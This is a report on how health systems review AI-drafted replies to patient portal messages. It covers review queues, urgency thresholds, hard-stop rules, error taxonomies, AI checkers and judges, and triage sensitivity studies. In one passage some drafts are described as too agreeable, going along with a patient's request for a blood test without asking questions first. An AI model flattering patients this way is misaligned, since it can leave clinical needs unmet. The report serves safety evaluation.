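# Clinician Review of AI-Drafted Health Advice: How Review Queues Work, How Escalation Thresholds Are Set, and What Reviewers Catch

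## What a review queue is and how a message passes through it

Many American health systems now use AI to draft replies to questions that patients send to a doctor's office. Each draft waits in a list, called the review queue, until a clinician approves, edits or discards it. This clinician, usually a physician or a nurse, is called the reviewer and is responsible for any reply that is sent. In some newer services, the AI acts first and clinicians check all or a sample of its decisions afterwards. Both kinds of review are meant to catch errors that could harm someone.

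### Portals, in-baskets and the growth of messaging

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients see test results, ask for refills and message their clinicians. By 2024, 92% of US hospitals offered secure messaging, according to federal figures reported in *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain* (Becker's Hospital Review). Messages arrive in the "in-basket", an inbox inside the electronic health record. Clinicians work through it between visits and often in the evening.

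The volume has several causes. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, point to federal incentives for electronic records and then to the pandemic, which raised message volume 157% above its earlier level. Volume has not come back down. A team at NYU Langone Health counted messages at more than 2,000 hospitals that use Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. As AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reported, the count went from 0.99 messages per active patient per year in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%. Office visits rose 17% over the same years and telephone calls fell only 6%, so the messages came on top of the old work. (A review of 366 earlier studies by Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, had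 rates per person levelling off. The Epic count is later and far larger, and it points the other way.)

Insurers pay for little of this. Medicare has billing codes for messages that need a medical decision and more than five minutes of a clinician's time, but Guo and colleagues found that few physicians use them. Emory Healthcare, a large system in Georgia, handles about 16,500 messages a day, and about 8,000 of those are from patients asking for medical advice, according to its nursing director, Ray Snider. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) describes Emory's whole process, and much of the account below follows it.

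### How widely clinicians use AI drafts

The practice dates from April 2023, when Epic announced a pilot of AI-written draft replies, according to the American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of physicians said they used AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a market-research firm's survey of executives at 120 health systems, 36% of which had the tool. That share had grown 80% in a year. The two figures are compatible, since a system can switch the tool on long before most of its doctors use it.

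Hospitals are also using AI drafts for new kinds of text. *Not 'built in a vacuum'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a Spanish version added at Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami. The safety of that version depends on having enough reviewers who read Spanish. Clinicians at Memorial Hermann, a Houston system, now get drafts that explain laboratory and imaging results (Memorial Hermann, 2026).

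### One message, step by step

Ruth, an invented patient, is 67 and takes lisinopril for her blood pressure. She writes: "Could you renew my lisinopril? I have three tablets left. Also my lips look puffy today, probably the new toothpaste." Somebody needs to phone Ruth now, even though her message reads like a refill request, because lisinopril can in rare cases make the lips and throat swell until the airway closes.

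**The message arrives.** The first problem is that Ruth sent her message through the portal. Portals are for matters that can wait, but some patients use them for urgent ones, and the delay is then a hazard whatever the reply says. In December 2025, Emory's staff completed 80% of advice requests within 24 hours and 91% within 48.

**Software sorts the message.** At Emory, an AI model assigns each advice request to one or more of 16 categories, such as medication, results or scheduling, and an urgency model flags about 3% of messages. Administrative messages then go to a department's clerical inbox, and the rest stay with clinical staff. Escalation means passing a message to a person, or to someone faster or more senior. If the software detects Ruth's refill request but misses what she wrote about her lips, her message is queued with the routine ones, which is a missed escalation. A needless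 escalation is the opposite mistake, such as treating a question about parking as urgent.

Sorting also changes which messages are left for reviewers. When Emory tried automatic routing in two neurology clinics, the clerical inboxes grew by 72% and 94%, and the clinical ones shrank by 8% and 12%. But the share of clinical messages that staff dealt with within a day fell, from 75% to 64% in one clinic. Snider explains that the easy messages were gone and the rest often needed a telephone assessment.

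The average life of a message at Emory fell from 6.55 days in December 2023 to 2.54 in December 2025. Snider gives AI drafts and routing too much credit for this drop. About 85% of it had happened by December 2024, before automatic routing began, and Emory also centralized its primary-care messages and enforced new refill rules that year.

**The AI gets the message and parts of the record.** The drafting model works from a prompt, a set of written instructions with data from the patient's record attached. Emory assembles the prompt from short pieces that depend on the message's category. A message about changing a drug after a blood test counts as both medication and results, so the prompt includes instructions for both. If Ruth's message is wrongly filed under medication alone, the model gets only the instructions for medication questions. The model also gets only the parts of the record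 that the health system chose to supply, so the draft can't account for a drug that is missing from the record or left out of the prompt.

A draft reply appears in about a minute. At UC San Diego Health, one of the first sites, drafts took an average of 55 seconds on one day in January 2024, and if none appeared within four minutes, the physician saw only the patient's message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes some real drafts from that pilot. One patient had a sore elbow, and the draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, although the tool was not supposed to give clinical advice of that kind. The physician kept the draft's first sentence, wrote that X-rays were unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination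 first.

The draft reply to Ruth might thank her for writing, promise the refill and suggest going back to the old toothpaste. It would be polite but dangerous, mostly because of what it leaves out. Omissions can come from the instructions as well as from the model. When Emory moved to a newer model in April 2026, its drafts tended to add advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. Emory then told the model to leave out precautionary emergency instructions unless a prompt explicitly asked for them. There are good reasons for this, since boilerplate warnings lengthen every reply and patients may learn to skip them, but the reviewer now has to add any warning that matters.

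**The reviewer uses, edits or ignores the draft.** In San Diego the screen offered two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". Emory limits the tool to physicians, advanced practice providers and nurses who have watched a training video, passed a quiz and signed a statement that they understand the AI's limits. Review is the main chance to stop an error, and sometimes it works. In another San Diego example, the draft offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose that the patient's pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the pleasantries almost word for word but replaced the offer with a concern about the dose's strength and side effects.

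In Ruth's case, the reviewer has to recognize that no written reply is adequate, which is harder than editing a draft. Under Emory's policy, if a message mentions symptoms that need looking into, staff open a telephone triage record and try to call the patient. They write only if nobody answers, and then briefly, to ask the patient to call back or seek emergency care. A reviewer who starts by editing the draft is not following this procedure.

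Many drafts never reach patients. Clinicians at one New York system used only 19.4% of them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), and the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. The error rate of drafts is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of the replies patients receive. It may be too high, because clinicians discard bad drafts, and it doesn't count mistakes that clinicians add.

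**The reply goes out.** A person must act before any draft is sent. WashU IT, describing the same Epic tool at Washington University in St. Louis, says that the AI never sends messages directly to patients. San Diego's replies carried a default line saying that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message, and in one printed example the line was in the draft before any doctor had reviewed or edited it. Once Ruth has the reply, only she or the next person to open her record can stop an error.

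### Four terms for judging a check

Software that flags urgent messages and clinicians who check drafts both pick a few bad items out of many good ones, so the same few terms describe how well each does it.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 20 of them need a person urgently. The **base rate** is the share of messages that are urgent, here 2%. **Sensitivity** is the share of urgent messages that the software flags. At 90% sensitivity, it flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. **Specificity** is the share of non-urgent messages that it correctly leaves unflagged. At 95% specificity, it leaves 931 of the 980 unflagged and wrongly flags 49. Staff therefore see 67 flagged messages, of which 18, or 27%, are urgent.

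If the base rate rises to 10% and the software stays the same, then in 1,000 messages it flags 90 of the 100 urgent ones and 45 of the 900 others, so two in three flags are correct. A clinic therefore can't predict much about what its staff will see from a vendor's sensitivity and specificity unless it knows its own base rate. That rate changes whenever routing removes the easy messages, as it did in Emory's neurology clinics.

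The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. Suppose 20 drafts in 1,000 contain a harmful error. A reviewer who stops 12 of them has a catch rate, or sensitivity, of 60%, and the residual error rate, the rate of harmful errors left after review, is 8 in 1,000. A second reviewer who approves every draft unread agrees with the AI every time and makes the right decision on 98% of them, but catches no errors. A high agreement rate between clinicians and an AI could therefore mean that the AI is excellent or that the clinicians aren't reading the drafts.

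**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the available evidence should overrule it. A reviewer may accept a wrong statement, such as the toothpaste theory, or may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, for example by assuming that Ruth's message is routine because it has no urgency flag. A low base rate of errors probably makes both worse, because a reviewer who has approved 200 sound drafts in a row has learned to trust the next one.

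### Where the clinician stands

Health services can put the clinician at four different points, and each arrangement leaves a different kind of error uncovered.

With **review before sending**, the arrangement in Ruth's story, a person must approve anything the AI writes before it reaches the patient. In principle, this can stop any error that is visible in the draft, the message or the record. It can't help when a message sits unopened, or when the software routes it to someone who lacks the training to see the danger. It also depends on how carefully the reviewer reads, and the log records the same click on "send" whether they spent two minutes on the draft or two seconds.

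**Live supervision** suits an AI that talks with patients directly, by chat or by voice. A clinician follows the conversation and can break in to ask a question the AI has missed, a problem that reviewing a finished draft handles badly. If the AI is discussing toothpaste with Ruth, the supervisor can ask whether she is having trouble breathing. But the patient receives each sentence at about the same time as the supervisor, so nobody can withdraw a bad one before it reaches her. Live supervision is also expensive, because one clinician can watch only a limited number of conversations at once. And people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, because the work is dull.

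In **review of every case afterwards**, the AI's answer or decision takes effect and a clinician looks at it later. Newer services such as the prescription pilots in Utah use arrangements of this kind, in which the AI may act first. What such review can prevent depends on whether the clinician sees the case before the harm occurs. If the AI renews the wrong drug at nine and a clinician sees it at noon, a call to the pharmacy may fix the mistake before the patient collects anything. But a patient who still has three tablets left may take one at ten, before the review. Later review protects well against slow, reversible mistakes and hardly at all against fast ones, so the length of the delay matters as much as checking every case.

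In **sampled review**, clinicians check a fraction of the AI's outputs, usually after they have taken effect, to learn how often it makes mistakes and whether it is getting worse. This doesn't protect patients outside the sample at the time, but it can prevent later cases of the same mistake if the sample includes an early one. Rare errors are easy to miss. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 messages a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000, for a total of ten errors. Reviewers who check a random 5% of the messages have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, so in most months they would find none, even if they recognized every error they saw.

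## Measuring what is wrong with the drafts

To calculate a catch rate, a clinic has to know how many drafts contained an error. It can't get this number by counting edits, because reviewers rewrite sound drafts to suit their own style and approve some drafts that contain errors. Someone has to read a set of drafts slowly, outside the queue, and record every error in each one. Two people will do this consistently only if they use the same list of error types.

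### The Stanford error list

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built such a list from Stanford Health Care messages. The researchers started with 246,588 threads sent between October 2024 and January 2025. After cleaning, they had 146,681 triplets from 11 specialties. Each triplet contained a patient's message, the AI's draft and the reply the clinician sent.

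Physicians and researchers first listed the mistakes they expected, which gave 37 codes. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, then labelled the errors in 1,000 triplets with these codes and proposed 13 new ones for errors that didn't fit. A physician merged duplicate codes and split those that were too broad, and the team coded another 100 messages by hand. The final list has 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, bias and stigmatization, privacy and security, and accessibility.

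The codes are specific enough to act on. "Incorrect Patient Name in Greeting" needs a software fix, while "Missed Safety Net Instructions" (no advice on what to do if symptoms get worse) may need a new prompt. The draft to Ruth would get the second code and "Missed Escalation of Care".

A physician then checked 100 drafts against the list, with access to the available record. At least one error appeared in 57 drafts, and 54 had an error in clinical reasoning. Sixteen had a communication error, two showed bias, one had an accessibility problem and none breached privacy.

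The 57% error rate in the sample of 100 overstates how often Stanford's drafts contain errors, because the team oversampled drafts flagged by its error checker, a second AI that looks for mistakes. The checker had flagged about half of the 100, compared with only 20% to 22%, depending on the version, of the 1,570 drafts they came from. Oversampling flagged drafts is sensible because physicians find more errors to study per hour of review.

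The published figures allow only a rough range for the corrected error rate. If 50 of the 100 drafts were flagged and all 50 had errors, then 7 of the 50 unflagged drafts, or 14%, had errors too. In the full set, where 20% of drafts were flagged, the error rate would then be about 31% (the flagged 20% plus 14% of the other 80%). If the flags were unrelated to errors, the rate would be 57% in both groups. The true rate for these drafts is probably between 31% and 57%, allowing for sampling error in a sample of 100. Clinicians used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts.

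All of this treats one physician's labels as the truth, and physicians can be unreliable at this work. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians marked AI answers as safe or unsafe, and the researchers had to throw out one physician's ratings for a whole batch. That physician had called 88% of the answers in the batch unsafe, against 6% in another batch, and had given nearly the same explanation for 79 of 90 answers. A clinic that labels its own drafts should have at least two people label some of the same drafts.

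### The error checker, step by step

Stanford's checker is meant to read each draft before a clinician does. It works in three steps.

**It looks up past replies.** Software has already converted every archived message into a list of 768 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a new message arrives, the software narrows the archive to the same physician, department and specialty, then retrieves the five most similar messages and the replies clinicians wrote. For Ruth, these might include another patient's question about lisinopril and swelling. A physician who checked 56 of these searches found about 86% helpful.

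In the detection step, a language model gets the patient's message, the draft, some data from the record and the five past exchanges, then decides whether the draft contains any error and explains why. The past exchanges provide background on how this clinic handles such questions. The model isn't instructed to imitate the old replies or compare the draft with them point by point.

If the model has found an error, it receives the full list of error codes with their definitions. It then classifies the error by picking the codes that apply, and gives a confidence score and a reason for each.

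The team ran the same checker with and without the past replies on the 100 drafts the physician had labelled, to find out what the replies add. In the table, precision is the share of the checker's codes that were right.

| On 100 drafts | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Codes the physician assigned | 102 | 102 |
| Codes the checker assigned | 132 | 134 |
| Correct | 30 | 59 |
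| Wrong | 102 | 75 |
| Missed | 72 | 43 |
| Sensitivity | 29% | 58% |
| Precision | 23% | 44% |

With past replies, the checker correctly named twice as many errors. Much of the gain was in naming the specific error. The improvement was smaller when the checker only had to get the broad domain right, with sensitivity rising from 58% to 64% and precision from 47% to 60%.

A reviewer using the better version of the checker on these 100 drafts would read 134 warnings, 75 of them wrong, and would get no correct warning for 43 of the errors. Many of the false alarms concerned style. The checker reported communication errors in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician did, often because it flagged clear instructions as ambiguous. It was also weak at detecting breaches of clinic workflow, understandably, since many of those rules are known only to staff and not written down. Its precision would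 probably be even lower in ordinary use, where errors are rarer than in this sample.

The flag counts are less encouraging. The version with past replies flagged 36 of the 100 drafts and the version without them flagged 43, while the physician found errors in 57. Even if every flagged draft had an error, the version with past replies missed at least 21 drafts with errors, and the version without them missed at least 14. Chen and colleagues count the drop in flags as a gain in specificity, which is partly right. But a clinic that planned to skim the unflagged drafts might be worse off with the version with past replies, even though it scores higher.

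### When an AI judge can be trusted

Researchers also use AI to grade past answers, and usually call it an AI judge. One at the Mayo Clinic did far better than Stanford's checker. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested it on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant that answered them directly. Two physicians graded each exchange, settled their disagreements, and judged 357 answers to be wrong. The AI judge caught 322 of these and wrongly flagged 50 good answers.

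(The paper's headline sensitivity of 94.6% is the share of *correct* answers that the judge passed. For wrong answers, which are what a review queue has to catch, the figure is 90.2%.)

The Mayo judge had an easier task. The assistant answers a limited range of questions from approved educational material, which the judge could also see. "Wrong" also included cases where the assistant couldn't answer because it hadn't found the relevant text, which are presumably easy to spot. The assistant and the judge both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may miss the same things. The 90.2% figure also counts a trivial miss the same as a dangerous one.

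AI judges do much worse when nobody has told them what a good answer should contain. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to identify answers to patients that left out something important. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To find 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

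Agreement between a judge and a clinician could also mislead. When both called an answer incomplete, they named the same gap only a quarter of the time. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the judge marked the answer as missing a list of warning signs and conditions such as preeclampsia. A reviewer who followed the judge would have lengthened the reply without addressing the clinician's concern. The strongest judge in this test was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, so a current model may do better.

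An AI judge can also catch every unsafe answer but wrongly flag many safe ones. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, the majority of physicians rated about 8 in 120 answers unsafe. The AI judge caught all of these, but it flagged 44% of all answers, so only 15% of its flags were correct.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested LLM judges on eight types of clinical error planted in the work of AI agents that use health records. The judges needed the data the agent had retrieved from the record to find errors hidden in its final answer. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped little, and medical models weren't necessarily better judges. If a clinic still wants a checker, the checker should get the record itself, and probably more of it than the drafting model got.

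### Errors that show and errors that don't

The draft to Ruth contains one bad sentence, about the toothpaste. A reviewer who knows the drug can see it and strike it out. The draft also fails to ask about her breathing and treats an emergency as a refill. These faults are harder to see because there is no sentence to strike out. A reviewer can spot a wrong name in the greeting by reading the draft alone, but has to compare the draft with the patient's message to notice an unanswered question, and may have to check the record to catch a wrong dose. To find a missing warning, the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

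Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, report that two Ohio State physicians reviewed 201 Epic drafts of replies to primary care messages and that 73% of the drafts had at least one limitation. The drafts were best at courtesy and at setting out routine next steps, and worst at giving information, where 89 fell short. In 58 of these, at least one reviewer thought the draft didn't address what the patient needed to know, and in 32 it was wrong about how the clinic works. Only 21 were simply wrong. One patient who asked about donating a kidney got information about donating blood.

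Some of the drafts were too agreeable. One went along with a request for a particular blood test when the clinician should have asked more questions first. Drafts were often poor at asking questions, and *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness at Dartmouth. The Ohio State team picked messages for variety, so its figures are not rates for an ordinary inbox. The figures may also be too low for some errors, because the reviewers saw only the message and the draft and couldn't catch a statement that the patient's chart contradicted.

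In a newer comparison, six clinicians who had the patients' charts rated three drafts for each of 51 messages that called for clinical judgement, without knowing which system had written which (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*). One draft was Epic's. The other two came from systems the Mayo Clinic runs itself, which search the hospital's records and a cancer treatment database, then write the reply with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a five-point scale of overall quality, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, the GPT-4.1 drafts 4.27 and the Gemini drafts 4.39. The clinicians thought about 70% of the Mayo drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's.

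The Mayo systems gained most on completeness and empathy, and less on correctness. The clinicians also agreed least about correctness. Their agreement was 0.25 for correctness and 0.61 for empathy, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. For one man with prostate cancer, all three systems recommended a PSA blood test every six months, which sounds reasonable but was wrong for him. A Gemini draft mentioned a drug that wasn't in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test, which is unnecessary. The study didn't count errors systematically, so its quality scores can't show which system is safest. A warm, detailed draft with one wrong test interval could well be more dangerous than a vague one, because the reviewer has less reason to check it.

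The Stanford data offer weak evidence that clinicians discard drafts with obvious flaws and keep those with subtle ones. The checker counted an average of 0.27 errors in drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in drafts they didn't. Incomplete answers, wrong names and data from another patient's chart were all less common in the used drafts, but missed escalations and missing safety instructions were slightly more common. The evidence is weak because the largest of these increases was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts among 132, and because the checker makes errors of its own.

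Omissions also appear to do the most harm. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. An AI grader checked the answers against a list of thousands of possible actions that experts had rated in advance, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, but that share is inflated because the grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

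*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from wrong statements. Average harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 on its scale across six models, while harm from wrong statements never exceeded 0.61. A version of Claude Opus did that scoring, and Opus was also one of the six models, so this result deserves less weight.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who tried AI summaries of patients' charts also reported missing information more often than invented facts. In one case of invented information, the summary called a heart valve narrowing "severe" when the chart said "moderate". A reviewer who relied on that summary to check a draft containing the same error would have missed it.

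### Ranking errors by frequency and severity

A clinic can't train reviewers to watch for 59 kinds of error at once, so it has to decide which matter most. The usual method is to estimate how often each error occurs and multiply that by a weight for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

Several groups have published severity scales that a clinic could use. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error in an AI-written visit note from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* grades severity as minor, major or critical. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24.

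The table below applies those last weights to invented counts from an invented clinic.

| Error in the draft | Drafts per 1,000 | Weight | Score | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on what to do if symptoms worsen | 20 | 8 | 160 | Thinking of what is absent |
| Urgent symptom treated as routine | 5 | 24 | 120 | Reading the patient's message for danger |
| Wrong clinic procedure | 90 | 1 | 90 | Knowing the local rules |
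| Patient's question left unanswered | 60 | 1 | 60 | Comparing draft and message |
| Drug or dose doesn't match the record | 6 | 8 | 48 | Opening the record |
| Wrong name in the greeting | 30 | 1 | 30 | Reading the draft |

If the errors were ranked by frequency, the wrong clinic procedure would come first and the urgent symptom last. With the weights applied, the top two types of error make up 12% of the errors but 55% of the total score. Neither is visible in the draft's wording, so a reviewer who only proofreads will tend to fix the errors lower in the table.

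The order depends on the weights, which nobody has measured. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because their ranking of AI systems stayed stable around those values, not because a severe error is known to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. With weights of 1, 3 and 9, the wrong clinic procedure would move to the top of this table and the urgent symptom would fall to fourth. A clinic should fix its weights before it sees the counts, and check whether a second set gives the same order. Multiplying also treats 24 wrong names as being as bad as one missed emergency, which few patients would accept, so it's better to look at the count of the worst errors by itself.

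That count is hard to get. If 5 drafts in 1,000 treat an urgent symptom as routine, a physician who labels 100 random drafts has a 61% chance of finding none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the physician would need to label about 600 drafts, which would take 30 hours at three minutes each. Looking mainly at suspicious drafts, as Stanford did, saves time, but the clinic then has to record how it chose them so that it can correct the error rate for that selection.

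### How far the results carry over to newer models

Most of this evidence is about older models. The Ohio State drafts came from GPT-3.5. Most of the 23 studies Hu and colleagues reviewed used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, including a 2024 test in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which about 7% of drafts risked severe harm or death. Chen and colleagues don't name the models that wrote and checked the Stanford drafts. Cao and colleagues compared Epic's drafts with drafts from newer models, but their Mayo systems also had different prompts and different access to the record, so the better scores can't be credited to the models alone.

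The old error rates are therefore a poor guide to what a clinic would find today. In the latest version of their study, which tested systems in mid-2026, Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing carried that potential in 37% of cases. The cases were doctors' questions to specialists, with details added so that they could be answered in writing, and patients' messages are often much less complete.

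The types of error should carry over better than the rates, because several come from what the model is given. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), researchers told models not to guess at a patient's condition and to ask for clarification when they lacked information. On average, 47.5% of responses still contained an error, and the best combination of model and context produced errors in 28.1%. A stronger model might identify a possible danger to Ruth's airway, but it can't determine whether she is struggling to breathe unless somebody asks her.

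The instructions given to the model also affect what is wrong with the drafts. At Emory, a count of missing safety advice from March 2026 would have been out of date after the model changed in April, and again after the new instructions that followed. Clinics need to repeat the count after any change to the model, its prompt or the data it receives, preferably before the new drafts reach the queue. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a test platform for this, which runs drafting and urgency-flagging prompts on patient messages outside the live record.

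## Deciding which messages go straight to a person

Some messages should go to a person without waiting for a draft, however good the draft would be. Clinics can identify them by topic, by hard stops (rules that always escalate a message when a named condition appears) or by a score. The score may estimate how urgent the message is or how sure the AI is of its answer, and the message is escalated when the score crosses a set level, called the threshold. A clinic probably needs all three methods, because they miss different messages.

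### Sorting by topic

A topic sorter classifies a message by its wording to determine who should handle it. To build one, people label thousands of old messages by hand and train a model to predict the labels from the wording. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, nurses with triage experience labelled more than 20,000 messages, according to *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*. Since May 2022, the software has sent messages to telephone agents, medical assistants, pharmacists or physicians. The team added a label only when staff had a procedure for handling messages of that type.

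Kaiser Permanente's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process* reports that over five months in 2023, the software labelled about three-quarters of nearly 5 million messages, and regional staff resolved 1.5 million before they reached a doctor. This saved doctors a lot of time, but the figures don't measure safety, because someone can resolve a refill request and overlook a symptom mentioned in the next sentence.

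A sorter that allows only one topic per message would probably file Ruth's under refills and miss her puffy lips. Training labels can cause this mistake. *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* had raters choose the one category that best fitted a message's main purpose. The raters also recorded urgency separately, so their ratings could still capture a danger, but a sorter trained only on the topic labels would learn to ignore secondary topics. Emory's sorter can give a message several categories, so it at least has a chance of flagging both the refill request and the puffy lips.

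Sorting messages by topic does more for safety when the topic involves a deadline. "I tested positive for Covid on Sunday, feeling okay" mentions no alarming symptoms, but antiviral treatment has to start within five days. *Use of Natural Language Processing of Patient-Initiated Electronic Health Record Messages* describes a classifier that separated messages about confirmed infections from other Covid messages and from unrelated ones, with 94% accuracy and 85% sensitivity. Patients who got treatment had waited an average of about six hours for a response, compared with about eight for those who didn't. The difference may have other causes, but a model that ranks messages by alarming symptoms could easily have left all of these at the bottom of the queue.

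### Hard stops

A hard stop is a rule that escalates a message whatever its score. Typical triggers are chest pain, suicidal thoughts, pregnancy and a patient's request to speak to a person. Clinicians can write these rules themselves, without training data, and anyone can read them. Hard stops matter most where the AI acts before a clinician reviews its work, as in Utah's prescription pilots.

The simplest hard stop is a keyword search, which can flag harmless messages and miss urgent ones. A search for "chest pain" flags "No chest pain" but misses "It feels like an elephant is sitting on me." It also misses "me duele el pecho" unless somebody has added the Spanish.

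Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested handwritten keyword and pattern rules on 2,000 text messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio who were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged each message and found a hazard in 165. The rules caught 10 of those and raised 32 false alarms.

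Catching those ten took only 42 flags in 2,000 messages, so the rules are still worth having. But a clinic can't treat a message as safe just because no rule flagged it.

Some of the information needed to escalate a message appears only in the patient's record. A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant may report a headache and blurred vision without mentioning her pregnancy, because she assumes her clinic knows. These symptoms can be signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. A rule for pregnant patients can flag her message only if it also checks her record. For Ruth, a similar rule might flag any mention of lips, tongue, face or throat when the medication list includes lisinopril or a related drug. It would still fail if another hospital had prescribed the drug and her clinic's list was out of date.

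Developers can also have a model recognize the condition, which should handle unusual wording better, but the rule may then fail to trigger consistently. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, has a banner that links users to a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it the case of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none of 16 after the researchers added normal blood results to the same case. Of 14 versions of cases involving suicidal thoughts, only 4 produced the banner at least once, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. Clinics should therefore test a model-based hard stop both with the plain condition and with irrelevant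 details added.

A patient's request for a person is the easiest condition to honour, since nobody has to infer anything. But the lack of a request is weak evidence that a message doesn't need a person, because patients often misjudge urgency. Patients who rated the urgency of their own messages on Kaiser's portal in Southern California were right only 44% of the time, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*.

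### Scoring urgency

An urgency score usually estimates how likely a clinician would be to call a message urgent, based on its text. Developers either train a model on messages that clinicians have labelled or prompt a large language model to judge urgency. With a trained model, the clinic can lower the threshold to catch more urgent messages, but this also causes more false alarms.

The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* describes a tool, built by Kaiser's Southern California group, that labels messages by topic and flags serious cases such as chest pain. TechTarget reports that a study of more than 3 million messages put the tool's accuracy at 81%, and that replies to high-acuity messages came after 5 hours instead of 22. The group also opened a central hub of clinicians to answer messages, so the faster replies can't be attributed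 to the software alone. The accuracy figure is also a poor guide to how many emergencies the tool misses, because urgent messages are rare. The designers accepted more false alarms on serious messages, knowing that this would lower the tool's scores on the usual measures.

Basu and colleagues do report sensitivity, and the results are poor. The table shows some of the tools they tested on the 2,000 Medicaid messages.

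| Tool | Hazards caught, of 165 | False alarms, of 1,835 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and pattern rules | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 237 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 |
| Simple model that weighs words, original threshold | 160 | 1,665 |
| Same model, higher threshold | 141 | about 1,320 |

The three large language models were instructed to put safety first and escalate when in doubt, but the best of them caught only a third of the hazards. The word-weighing model caught nearly all the hazards by flagging more than 90% of messages. With the higher threshold, it still sent 73% of messages to a clinician. One version of the network's own software, tuned for high sensitivity on other messages, caught only 4 hazards, presumably because its threshold didn't suit these messages.

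Combining tools helped less than one might hope. Of the 244 messages that at most one of thirteen tools flagged, 10 (4.1%) were hazards. The rate for all messages was 8.2%, so a message that nearly every tool left unflagged was still half as likely to be a hazard as the average message.

Capable models seem to have done badly partly because the real messages were written in ordinary language. On 41 scenarios written by physicians, Claude found 81% of the hazards, and it found all of them when the researchers supplied similar labelled messages as examples. On the real messages, it found 30% without examples and 22% with them. The real messages had a lower reading level, and 59% contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scripted ones. The scripted hazards may also have been clearer, as invented cases tend to be. The three physicians agreed closely about which real messages were hazardous,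 so the hazards were presumably recognizable from the text.

These patients were also heavy users of emergency departments, and the researchers had removed purely administrative messages, which are easy to leave unflagged. Another clinic or a newer model might get better results. Still, the gap between scripted and real messages is a reason to distrust results on invented ones. In 2024, Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues found in *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* that GPT-4 sorted 93% of 150 simulated messages correctly, but even on these it underrated 4 of 50 emergencies in its first run.

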